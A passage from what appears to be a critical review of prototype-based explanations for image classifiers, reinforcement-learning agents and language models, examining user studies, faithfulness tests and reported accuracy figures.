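Workers accepted almost all of TesNet's prototypes as showing a relevant part of the object, but accepted fewer than half of its matches. So even when a prototype clearly shows a bird's head, the network may match it to a part of another photograph that doesn't look like it. The instructions asked for "conceptually" similar regions and gave a cat's face and paws as an example of very different ones. A network that matched the two by fur colour would have failed even if it had measured the colour correctly, because the test only measures whether people recognise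 the similarity.

In the last column, workers could guess ProtoPNet's decision for 96.0% of the photographs. This shows that people can follow the final sum, but not that they understand the similarities that go into it. The workers saw the ten best-matching prototypes with a relative similarity score and a class number beside each, so they could find the answer by comparing scores and counting class numbers without looking at the pictures. Davoodi and colleagues also used only photographs for which these ten prototypes were enough to give the network's original decision. The task was also different from the one in HIVE, because these workers only had to say which species the network had chosen, whereas HIVE's participants had to judge which one was correct.

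For ProtoPool, even the final sum was hard to follow. Each prototype belonged to several classes, and only 12% of the model's decisions on birds stayed the same when the sum was limited to the top ten prototypes.

*Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* reports a study in which 15 people looked at prototypes for ten everyday classes, such as snowmobiles. They correctly guessed the class from ProtoPNet's prototypes 98% of the time and from ProtoTree's 55% of the time, but only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's counted as totally useful for identifying the class. The guessing rate can be higher because one prototype that shows a whole snowmobile is enough to guess the class, even if the other nine show snow.

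In the same paper, the researchers tested the networks on artificial pictures of simple shapes, where they knew which parts defined each class, such as a cube, a sphere and a cone. In one dataset, ProtoPNet was highly accurate although all its prototypes for one of the three classes showed the background. In a simpler dataset, ProtoTree matched a prototype of a cube's edges to a sphere. These failures are harder to excuse than those on birds, because telling a cube from a sphere takes no expert knowledge.

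### What a preference shows

People can like prototype explanations without judging the matches correctly. Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Help Me Help the AI*, interviewed 20 users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds. They showed each user three of the app's identifications with four types of explanation: heatmaps, similar photographs, lists of named features, and prototypes. Fourteen users liked prototypes best, often because birders also point to particular parts when they explain an identification to each other.

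The researchers did not have access to Merlin's models, so they made up all the explanations and told the participants so. The preference therefore can't be evidence that such explanations are faithful. It does show that people find the format intuitive and can imagine using it, for example to learn to identify birds on their own. For that purpose, an explanation has to point out reliable features of the species, which need not be the ones the network used.

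One participant feared that a convincing explanation of a wrong identification would teach users something false, and others asked whether the explanations would reflect how the app really worked. A few found some prototypes ambiguous, and one had to compare the two pictures closely to work out what the prototype stood for.

The HIVE participants also valued explanations enough that, on average, they would have given them up only for a model that was 6.2 percentage points more accurate in low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate in high-risk ones. After the task, they rated their understanding of the method at 3.8 on average, where 3 means fair and 4 means good. When they learned how well they had done, the average fell to 3.5. People's sense that they understand an explanation is therefore not a reliable measure of whether they do. The same caution applies to the 50 people in Jia and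 colleagues' 2026 study who preferred AMP's explanations to ProtoPNet's, since they too judged the explanations by how they looked.

### Naming the trait behind a match

One remedy is to tell the user which visual property produced the match. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* does this for five properties: hue, saturation, contrast, shape and texture. The method makes a version of the photograph in which one property is weaker or different. For example, it shifts all the hues, warps the outlines or smooths away fine texture. It then measures the similarity again at the same location. If g is the original score and ĝ the new one, the importance of the property is

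φ = g − ĝ.

Suppose a patch scores 5.0, and its score falls to 4.8 with a different hue and to 2.0 without the fine texture. Hue then has an importance of 0.2 and texture 3.0, so the user can tell that hue hardly affected the score.

The method describes a prototype in general by averaging the importance value φ over the training photographs, with each photograph weighted by its original score g. Without the weights, photographs that do not contain the prototype would make every property look unimportant. For two photographs with scores of 5 and 0.5 and importance values of 2 and 0, the plain average is 1, but the weighted average is 10/5.5, or about 1.8.

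In the paper's main example, the prototype shows a green bird, the spotted catbird, and the matching patch comes from a bird of a different colour. The network matched the birds' dotted pattern. The scores show that texture, contrast and shape mattered and hue did not. Without the scores, the pair looks like a mistake.

These scores come from changes to the input, not anyone's opinion, so they can correct a misreading that no heatmap would reveal. However, smoothing an image changes its contrast as well as its texture, so the five properties are not fully separate. If either colour or texture alone is enough for a match, removing one at a time may make both look unimportant. The list also contains only properties the researchers thought of. Traces of JPEG compression, for instance, would probably show up as "texture", and the user might take that to mean feathers.

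### Training the encoder to agree with people

Another approach is to change the similarity itself. Hoffmann and colleagues tried adversarial training, in which the network learns from images with small harmful changes. This made it much harder for such changes to move the matches, but it also made the networks far less accurate.

| Encoder | Photographs with a moved match, ordinary training | With adversarial training | Accuracy, ordinary training | With adversarial training |
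|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 99.5% | 34.0% | 75.8% | 56.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 93.0% | 27.0% | 79.6% | 58.8% |

Few users would give up about 20 percentage points of accuracy for this, especially because the problem remained in about a third of the photographs.

Compression was easier to deal with. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed each training image with a probability of 50%, regardless of its species, so the network could no longer use compression to predict the species. On uncompressed test photographs, accuracy was 76.3% with ResNet-18, 77.7% with ResNet-34 and 76.3% with VGG-19. Compared with ordinary training, only ResNet-34 lost more than a tenth of a percentage point. In the examples they examined, the scores also changed less between the compressed and uncompressed versions of a photograph, though some differences remained. This remedy works only if developers already suspect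 which irrelevant property the network might use.

A more direct approach would be to learn from human judgements of similarity. One could show people three patches, ask which two are most alike and use the answers as triplets for the triplet loss. The encoder's distances should then agree with human judgements more often, at least on patches like those people judged. But 30 photographs of one species contain 1,470 patches, which form more than a million pairs, so people could judge only a tiny share of them. They might also overlook the small differences that separate two species, and an encoder that copied their judgements closely could lose accuracy. An invisible change to an image could also still move the match, because the loss constrains the encoder only on the training images.

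### Letting users reject prototypes

Users can also correct a network after training. Gerstenberger, Wiegand and colleagues (2022) propose in *But that's not why* to show users the prototypes and let them reject those that do not show a bird. In their ProtoPNets, between 157 and 251 of the 2,000 prototypes did not show a bird, and some of these had considerable weight in the decisions.

The simplest correction is to leave the rejected prototypes out of the final sum. After retraining the last layer, accuracy was 77.6%, almost the same as the original 77.8%. The other method replaces the rejected prototypes by storing their vectors and adding a penalty to the loss when a prototype comes close to one of them. The penalty is ProtoPNet's similarity score divided by its maximum, so it equals 1 when the prototype and the stored vector coincide. Some prototypes move to a different part of the background,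 so the user has to repeat the procedure.

After five rounds and about 350 clicks, no prototype lay entirely off the bird. The number of prototypes with at least 75% of their area on the bird rose from 1,077 to 1,583, but accuracy fell to 74.9%. Gerstenberger and colleagues simulated the clicks from hand-drawn outlines of the birds, so the experiment does not show how consistently real users would choose or whether they would understand the result better.

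The method also relies on ProtoPNet's imprecise boxes to decide what a prototype shows. It can leave the encoder unchanged, in which case the branch behind a bird could still affect the scores even though the user saw only pictures of birds.

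## Prototype explanations of reinforcement-learning agents and language models

The bird networks classify photographs themselves, so their prototypes can explain the networks' own decisions. Researchers have also used prototypes to explain existing models, such as an agent that plays a video game or a large language model. These designs fall into three groups, based on which model's decisions the prototypes explain.

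| Design | How it works | Whose decisions it explains |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper | Keeps the encoder of a trained model and replaces the last layer with comparisons to prototypes | The wrapper's own, which can differ from those of the original model |
| Surrogate | Trains a separate prototype network to give the same outputs as the original model | The surrogate's own, which are evidence about the original only if both reach their outputs in the same way |
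| Built-in prototypes | Trains a model that contains prototypes | The model's own, if its output depends on the prototypes |

The explanations can look identical, so a user may not notice that the prototypes describe a different model from the one she wants to understand.

### A wrapper around a trained agent

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high reward. At each step, the agent receives a state, such as the latest frames of a video game, and its policy determines the action. Kenny, Tucker and Shah introduced the Prototype-Wrapper Network, or PW-Net, in 2023 to explain agents that have finished training. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) describes how PW-Net works and proposes a new way to choose its prototypes.

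The original agent encodes a state as an embedding z and computes its action scores as Wz + b. PW-Net keeps the encoder and replaces this last layer. The score of action i becomes

Σ_j W′_ij log((d_ij² + 1)/(d_ij² + ε)),

where d_ij is the distance from the embedding to prototype j of that action. The logarithm is the similarity score from ProtoPNet. People set the weights W′ by hand and, in the original version, also pick the prototypes, which are states that they consider typical of an action.

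The wrapper's new layer can choose a different action from the agent's old one. Suppose an agent scores "left" by the first coordinate of z and "right" by the second, so it steers left at (0.8, 0.6). The wrapper has a "left" prototype at (1, 0.1) and a "right" prototype at (0.6, 0.7), and the agent takes the labelled action at each. The squared distances from (0.8, 0.6) to these prototypes are 0.29 and 0.05. With weights of 1 and ε = 0.0001, "left" scores 1.49 and "right" scores 3.04, so the wrapper steers right.

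The explanation would then be for an action the agent did not take, even though the wrapper uses the agent's own embedding and both prototypes are correct examples of its behaviour. Training can make such disagreements rarer, but the architecture still allows them. Vamshi and Yang consider this an advantage because it lets PW-Net "avoid completely mimicking the policy" and match human choices better. That is reasonable if the wrapper takes over the driving, but if the original agent keeps driving, the wrapper is only a surrogate that shares its encoder.

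### Choosing the wrapper's prototypes automatically

People can pick typical states from a driving game by looking at the pictures. This is much harder in the Humanoid Standup task, where a state is a long list of physical measurements and the agent has 17 continuous controls. Vamshi and Yang therefore select the prototypes automatically:

1. They run the trained agent and record the embedding and the action at each step.
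2. They use the actions as class labels. If an action consists of several continuous values, its label is the component with the largest absolute value.
3. They train a small network that maps each embedding, usually about 100 numbers, to 50 numbers. Its loss is the sum of a version of Proxy-Anchor, with one proxy per action, and a manifold loss.
4. For each action, they take the recorded state nearest to a running average of the proxy as the prototype.
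5. They keep these prototypes fixed and train PW-Net with them.

The second step discards the direction of an action, so turning a joint forwards at full strength and turning it backwards at full strength get the same label. One prototype must then represent both. In the driving game, by contrast, left and right have separate labels.

The manifold loss is meant to preserve the shape of the data. It assumes that the embeddings lie near a curved surface, called a manifold, that is nearly flat at close range. The method fits a flat three-dimensional patch to the neighbours of a point and splits the way to another point into a distance p along the patch and a distance o at right angles to it. The similarity of the two points is

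s = 1 / ((1 + o²)^N_α · (1 + p)^N_β),

averaged over both directions. For each pair, the loss is (δ(1 − s) − d)², where d is the distance between the two points in the small network's output. With δ = 2, N_α = 4 and N_β = 0.5, two embeddings that lie 1 apart along the patch have a similarity of 0.71 and should end up 0.59 apart. If they lie 1 apart at right angles to the patch, the similarity is 0.06 and they should end up 1.88 apart.

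The printed version of Proxy-Anchor contains an error. The original loss uses cosine similarity, which rises as two vectors get closer, and Vamshi and Yang replace it with Euclidean distance, which falls. But their formula keeps the original signs. For a single positive at distance d, with a margin of 0.1 and α = 10, it gives

log(1 + exp(−10(d − 0.1))),

which is 0.69 at a distance of 0.1 but only 0.02 at 0.5. Minimizing this would push states away from the proxy of their own action, and the other half of the formula would pull states with different actions towards it. Reversing the sign in both exponents would correct the formula. The text describes the intended behaviour correctly, so this may be only a misprint. The published code would show which signs the training actually used.

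Another problem is that the method selects prototypes in a different space from the one in which the wrapper compares them. It finds the state nearest to the proxy in the small network's 50-number space, which PW-Net does not use. The encoder, the prototypes and the weights are all fixed when PW-Net's own training starts, so this training presumably adjusts a further transformation of the embeddings. The displayed picture can still be exact, because the wrapper can encode the chosen state and compare new states with the result. But the manifold loss does not ensure that a state typical of its action in the 50-number space is also typical by the wrapper's measure of distance.

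### Equal rewards do not show equal actions

Vamshi and Yang tested the method on six standard tasks. The table gives the average reward, where higher is better.

| Task | Original agent | Wrapper, automatic prototypes | Wrapper, earlier ways of choosing | Wrapper, k-means prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 12.07 | 14.96 | 10.72 | −19.47 |
| BipedalWalker | 312.32 | 312.10 | 308.27 | −105.68 |
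| Car Racing | 219.56 | 220.91 | 220.72 | −1.56 |
| Lunar Lander | 214.75 | 218.01 | 216.38 | −423.41 |
| Acrobot | −85.54 | −83.12 | −84.67 | – |
| Humanoid Standup | 74,930.50 | 75,112.60 | 74,980.37 | – |

The k-means prototypes are the centres of clusters within each action's states. They failed on all four tasks for which the paper gives results, so the wrapper's performance clearly depends on the choice of prototypes. The reason they failed is less clear, because the "earlier" method for Acrobot and Humanoid Standup used the mean embedding of each action, and there the wrapper did about as well as the agent. K-means with one cluster per action would produce those same prototypes.

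The advantage over human-chosen prototypes in Pong is also uncertain. Vamshi and Yang could not reproduce the human choices for Pong and Car Racing, so they copied the rewards for those choices from the original PW-Net paper. The Pong rewards of 14.96 and 10.72 therefore come from separate experiments.

Rewards are a poor measure of whether the wrapper explains the agent, because different actions can earn the same reward. In BipedalWalker, the rewards of 312.10 and 312.32 could come from identical actions or from different ways of walking. In Pong, the wrapper scored 2.89 points more than the agent, while the reported variation was less than half a point for each, so the wrapper almost certainly chose different actions in some states. Although the wrapper played better, these differences count against it as an explanation of the original agent. Vamshi and Yang do not report how often the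 wrapper and the agent chose the same action in the same state, although they could easily have computed this from their recorded data.

They also ran a study with two groups of 25 people. One group saw the automatically selected prototypes for Car Racing. The other group read only that the car had learned from millions of simulations and that no explanation was available. Everyone then looked at 20 situations and rated on a five-point scale whether the car would drive safely. The groups gave similar ratings for the ten ordinary situations, in which the car drove safely. The car failed in the other ten, which had new types of road and red obstacles, and the group with prototypes was more likely to expect these failures.

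This suggests that the pictures helped people anticipate failures, although the paper reports no significance test. The result does not show that the pictures reflected how the car chose its actions. Seeing several ordinary roads may have helped people notice that a red obstacle was unusual, and randomly chosen states from the game might have had the same effect. The sentence about millions of simulations may also have made the other group more trusting. Participants rated the human-chosen prototypes as slightly more representative for every action except acceleration.

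### A surrogate for a game-playing agent

*ProtoX* (Ragodos, Lin and colleagues, 2022) directly measured how well a surrogate agrees with the agent it explains. The surrogate learns only from recorded states and the actions the agent took in them. It works without access to the agent's encoder or the game, so it has to learn its own notion of similarity.

It does so with a contrastive loss on four states at a time. The anchor a and the positive p are close together in time and received the same action. One negative, n, is also close in time but received a different action, and the other, n′, comes from a distant part of the game. With these letters standing for the states' embeddings, the loss is

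max(0, ‖a − p‖² − ‖a − n‖² + m₁) + max(0, ‖a − p‖² − ‖n − n′‖² + m₂).

The first part, the triplet loss, trains the encoder to separate two nearly identical frames if the agent ran in one and jumped in the other. The second part pushes the two negatives apart. The formula doesn't directly push the anchor away from the distant state, so that push has to come from other groups of four in which the anchor serves as n.

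This training favours states that look alike, but a Super Mario agent may jump for the same reason over holes and pipes, which look different. Ragodos and colleagues therefore freeze the encoder and add a linear layer A, which can bring such states closer together. A penalty on ‖AᵀA − I‖² limits how far the layer can change the distances.

The penalty restricts the changes in distance that the layer is meant to make. If AᵀA equalled I, A would preserve every distance, so it could not move the hole closer to the pipe. If AᵀA differs from I by at most 0.2 in the spectral norm, squared distances can shrink by at most 20%, so a distance of 1 can fall only to 0.89. In the paper's example, the layer still brought a pipe into the 30 states most similar to a hole.

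ProtoX then computes the similarity exp(−0.05d) to each prototype and adds up the weighted similarities for each action. It uses ProtoPNet's cluster and separation terms, and every 25 rounds of training it replaces each prototype with the nearest recorded state. After training, it merges identical prototypes and adds their weights. Merging shortens the explanation without changing the outputs. For the first level of Super Mario, merging reduced 350 prototypes to 17.

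Ragodos and colleagues trained ProtoX on 30,000 recorded steps per game and tested it on 10,000 others. They also tested it on flip points, states where the agent's action differs from its previous one. The agent repeats its previous action in most frames, so flip points are the harder test. They compared ProtoX with an ordinary image classifier trained on the same data.

| Game | ProtoX, all states | Ordinary network, all states | ProtoX, flip points | Ordinary network, flip points |
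|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 95% | 95% | 84% | 80% |
| Seaquest | 96% | 98% | 87% | 99% |
| Super Mario 1-1 | 93% | 99% | 94% | 97% |
| Super Mario 8-3 | 95% | 99% | 89% | 99% |

ProtoX reproduced most of the agent's actions, and a user can discard an explanation whenever ProtoX's action differs from the agent's. But even perfect agreement would not show that the two selected actions on the same basis. In Rudin's example, an explanation based on race could match the predictions of a model that used only age and criminal history.

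Ragodos and colleagues trained an agent that never jumped and always ran into the first enemy. ProtoX matched the moment before the collision to an open stretch at the start of the game, and a map of important pixels highlighted the blue sky. They conclude that the agent looked only at the sky. But the map shows which pixels affected ProtoX's similarity score, and ProtoX has its own encoder. Because the agent never jumps, ProtoX can also predict its actions without learning to recognize enemies. The agent may have ignored the enemy too, but this experiment can't establish that.

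A prototype can be hard to understand even when the surrogate matches the agent's action. In Seaquest, an underwater shooting game, the agent learned to fire before enemies came into view. Some prototypes therefore show the agent shooting at nothing, and Ragodos and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation does not reveal that the agent anticipates the enemies.

### Prototypes in a text classifier

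Proto-lm, the text classifier by Xie and colleagues, has built-in prototypes. Training fine-tunes a pretrained language model such as BERT, which serves as the encoder, together with a prototype layer. The prototypes therefore explain the decisions of the resulting classifier, not those of the original language model.

Proto-lm averages the word embeddings of each text using learned attention weights. It inverts the Euclidean distance from this average to each prototype to get a similarity, and a linear layer turns the similarities into class scores. Each prototype therefore contributes to a class score only through its similarity multiplied by a weight, but Xie and colleagues choose which prototypes to display by similarity alone.

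Proto-lm's loss encourages duplicate prototypes more than ProtoPNet's does. ProtoPNet needs only one prototype of the correct class to be close to an input. Proto-lm penalizes the average distance to the K farthest prototypes of the correct class, so a large K draws many of them towards every text in that class. With 500 prototypes per class, the share of prototypes that matched different training texts was highest at K = 1 and fell sharply as K rose, while accuracy rose slightly.

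In the faithfulness test by Xie and colleagues, removing more of the most similar prototypes lowered the model's confidence further, while removing the least similar ones had little effect. The nearest prototypes therefore influence the output on average.

They also asked online workers to predict the model's answers. When shown the five most similar prototypes, workers matched 90.0% of the answers on a two-class film-review task, compared with 42.3% when the prototypes were random. The random prototypes seem to have misled them, since guessing would give about 50%. The model was about 97% accurate on this task, so a worker who ignored the prototypes and judged every review correctly would have matched about 97% of its answers, more than the 90.0% that workers matched with the similar prototypes.

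The prototypes reduced accuracy only slightly, if at all. Over seven tasks and up to five encoders, Proto-lm scored between 0.9 percentage points below and 6.1 points above the same language model with an ordinary final layer. The largest gains were on RTE, a small dataset for testing whether one sentence follows from another. Xie and colleagues tuned Proto-lm separately for each task but took many of the baseline results from earlier papers, so tuning may account for some of these gains.

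### A surrogate for language models

*Making Sense of LLM Decisions* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2026) uses a surrogate called ProtoSurE to explain how a large language model classifies texts. ProtoSurE splits a text into sentences, uses a separate text encoder to embed each sentence, and computes the embedding's cosine similarity to every prototype. A linear layer turns these similarities into class scores for each sentence, and ProtoSurE sums the scores over all sentences to get its prediction.

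In the paper's example, one sentence in a hotel review is about a spotless room. That sentence has a similarity of 0.92 to a cleanliness prototype, whose weight for "positive" is 0.95, so it adds 0.92 × 0.95 = 0.87 to the positive score. A sentence about helpful staff adds 0.88 × 0.80 = 0.70, and one about breakfast adds 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45. The positive score totals 2.02, and the negative score is 0.45. The example leaves out each sentence's similarities to all the other prototypes.

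ProtoSurE learns from the language model's answers and needs no correct labels. Across four language models and four datasets, it agreed with the language model on an average of 89.6% of texts. In the main table, agreement ranged from 70.2% for Llama-3.2-3B on encyclopedia entries to 98.6% for Qwen2.5-7B on hotel reviews. High agreement on an easy task is weak evidence that ProtoSurE has captured anything specific to the language model, because any two good classifiers will agree about most hotel reviews.

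ProtoSurE guides its attention with scores from a separate method, which uses information from inside the language model to estimate how much each word affected the model's answer. Wei and colleagues tested ProtoSurE without these scores and report that the scores raised average agreement for Llama-3.1-8B from 91.1% to 91.9%. But the 91.9% average uses 86.2% for a dataset of consumer complaints, where the paper's other tables give 83.2%. With the lower figure, the average would be 90.9%, and the scores would have brought no improvement. The surrogate can evidently imitate the answers almost as well without information about how the language model computed them.

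Wei and colleagues also deleted the sentences that ProtoSurE ranked highest and measured how far the language model's confidence fell. The drops listed for three language models average 0.175, compared with 0.138 for the best of four methods that score individual words. (The table gives ProtoSurE's average as 0.192, which does not match its entries.) On GPT-4o-mini, confidence fell by only 0.005, although the three other methods tested on that model all did worse.

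This test is useful evidence because it changes the language model's own input. It shows that ProtoSurE is fairly good at finding sentences that affect the model's output, but it does not test the prototypes. The model may have used the sentence about the room without comparing it to anything like a cleanliness prototype.

As in earlier text classifiers, the user also sees the training sentence nearest to each prototype, and its embedding may differ from the prototype, which starts as a cluster centre and changes during training. Keeping the prototypes fixed at the cluster centres lowered agreement for Llama-3.1-8B from 90.9% to 89.7%. The original language model stays in use unchanged, so it loses no accuracy.

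### Prototypes that route information

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. In an ordinary transformer, self-attention passes information between tokens. *Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) replaces self-attention with 32 prototypes in each layer. Each prototype controls a channel through which tokens pass information to later tokens.

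Let x_j be the vector at an earlier position and P_k a prototype. The share of x_j's information that goes into channel k is

exp(x_j·P_k/τ) / Σ_l exp(x_j·P_l/τ),

where τ is a learned temperature. The channel keeps a running average of what it receives, in which older information counts less. If its weight shrinks by a factor β at each token, it halves after −ln 2/ln β tokens, which is about 7 tokens for β = 0.9 and 69 for β = 0.99. A later token reads from the channels with weights of a similar form.

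These weights depend on dot products, not distances, so a token can send most of its information to a distant prototype. For the token vector (1, 0), an identical prototype has a dot product of 1, while a prototype at (3, 3), about 3.6 away, has a dot product of 3 and gets the larger share. The prototypes also aren't embeddings of training examples, so Yordanov and colleagues interpret each one by collecting the texts that activate it most strongly and having GPT-5.1 name their common theme.

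A prototype affects the output by changing which information reaches later tokens and layers, so a final sum doesn't show its contribution. The researchers tested this influence by closing individual channels.

| Word or phrase | Largest drop in probability | Average change in probability | Average change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| women | 16.60% | −3.13% | −0.08% |
| girls | 10.67% | −2.36% | −0.18% |
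| COVID | 21.97% | −4.52% | +0.76% |
| New Zealand | 21.54% | −9.96% | +1.62% |
| mental | 2.20% | −0.73% | −1.20% |

Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts text in general, so disrupting these prototypes mainly affected the related words and did little other damage. Disrupting a "male" prototype raised the probability of "women" by up to 16.95%, while disrupting a control prototype had almost no effect. This is direct evidence that these prototypes affect the output. The average effects are modest, however, and when the researchers tested several prototypes or training runs for a word, the table uses the strongest reductions. For "mental", the largest drop was only 2.20%.

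Another experiment gave only weak support for the paper's conclusion that prototypes actively mediate the model's robustness. Yordanov and colleagues made small changes to a sentence, such as adding a typo, and then forced the model to use the channel weights from the original sentence. If small changes affect the output through the channels, this should move the prediction back towards the original one. The average relative improvement was zero or negative for five of the seven kinds of change and at most 1.3% for the other two.

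At the larger of the two sizes trained, the prototype model reached a perplexity of 29.5, compared with 25.8 for a transformer with self-attention. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, it averaged 67.6 and the transformer 71.6. The perplexity gap was wider for small models on long texts of 2,048 tokens, at 83.0 against 61.9. But the prototype model's computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the transformer's grows with the square of the length. The prototype model's generated text also did better than the transformer's when compared by an automatic judge.

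### Prototypes that add up to a language model's prediction

PRISM, the model that Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) present in *Prototype Language Models*, promises an explanation closer to ProtoPNet's, in which the contributions of a few prototypes add up to the score of each possible next token. Let z be the last hidden state of a transformer, the vector from which an ordinary language model computes the scores Wz. PRISM measures the cosine similarity between z and thousands of prototypes, sets negative values to zero and keeps the k largest, a₁, …, a_k. It then splits z into a weighted sum of these prototypes and a remainder:

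r = z − Σ a_i p_i,

scores = Wr + Σ a_i Wp_i.

For the sentence "it can be fixed with a little …", the display shows that a prototype for idioms supports "bit" and one for practical actions supports "help" and "work". Next to each prototype, it shows training texts with similar hidden states.

The sum is always exact, but only because r is defined so that the prototypes cancel and leave Wz. Suppose z = (0.8, 0.6) and a token's score is the first coordinate, 0.8. If the only prototype is (0.6, 0.8), its similarity is 0.96, so it contributes 0.576 and the remainder contributes 0.224. If the only prototype is (1, 0), it contributes all 0.8 and the remainder contributes nothing. Both explanations add up to 0.8 but divide it differently, and the model predicts the same token with either prototype or with none.

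Replacing the prototypes after training would change ProtoPNet's output but not PRISM's, so PRISM's prototypes describe a hidden state that the transformer computed without them. They can still influence the model during training, because additional losses train the transformer to produce hidden states that cluster around the prototypes and that a few prototypes can reconstruct. When Ley and colleagues added prototypes to a model that was already trained, the average similarity between a prototype and its nearest token was at most 0.47, compared with 0.99 when they trained everything together from the start. PRISM does not replace prototypes with real examples, since Ley and colleagues regard each prototype as the centre of a cluster of contexts.

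One test of the prototypes' importance used a small model trained on children's stories, whose normal loss was 1.25. Removing the remainder of the hidden state raised the loss by 0.64, which nearly doubles the perplexity, while removing the prototype part raised it by 8.08. But the increases were almost the same, 0.61 and 7.92, for a version trained without the clustering losses, in which the "prototypes" were mostly far from any real token. The test shows that removing most of the hidden state ruins the prediction, however the state is divided.

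In one sentence where the next word was "cake", the prototype that contributed most in the version without clustering favoured words such as "tiger", "gorilla" and "child". In the version with clustering, the main contributor favoured "cake", "pastry" and "batter". Both sums were exact, but only the one with clustering would make sense to a user. Clustering raised the loss by less than 0.01.

The sum can be long even when it makes sense. The medium-sized models used up to 256 prototypes for each token, and the largest, with 1.6 billion parameters, used up to 32. In the example about fixing things, the display shows four prototypes and combines the other twelve with the remainder.

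One can also edit the sum, for instance by leaving out a prototype while keeping the remainder fixed. Ley and colleagues report that suppressing selected prototypes removed unwanted behaviour without measurable loss in text quality. The prototypes affect the output of the edited model. Such edits show that a prototype's direction is useful for control, but the unedited model did not need the prototype to make its prediction.

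The paper's method for tracing predictions to training data also assumes that the remainder stays fixed. It estimates how each training text would change a prediction by moving the prototypes. In the real model, the remainder would cancel that change. The estimates still overlapped substantially with those of EK-FAC, an established method, and took about 1/470 of the time. They may therefore be useful for finding relevant training texts, even though they do not measure an effect that the prototypes have on the unedited model.

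The table compares PRISM with ordinary transformers trained on the same 10 billion tokens. The figures are average accuracies on seven tasks.

| Training data and size | Ordinary transformer | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu, 124 million parameters | 44.23% | 42.91% |
| FineWeb-Edu, 350 million | 46.20% | 44.88% |
| FineWeb-Edu, 760 million | 47.35% | 45.22% |
| FineWeb-Edu, 1.6 billion | 48.89% | 48.95% |
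| Nemotron, 1.6 billion | 49.67% | 47.32% |

Since the prototypes cancel out of the scores, the losses in accuracy presumably come from the additional training objectives. The tie at 1.6 billion parameters comes from a later, stronger run with more prototypes in total but fewer per token, so it is not evidence that the loss in accuracy disappears as models grow. On the Nemotron data, PRISM needed 50 billion tokens to reach 49.75%, about what the ordinary transformer reached with 10 billion.
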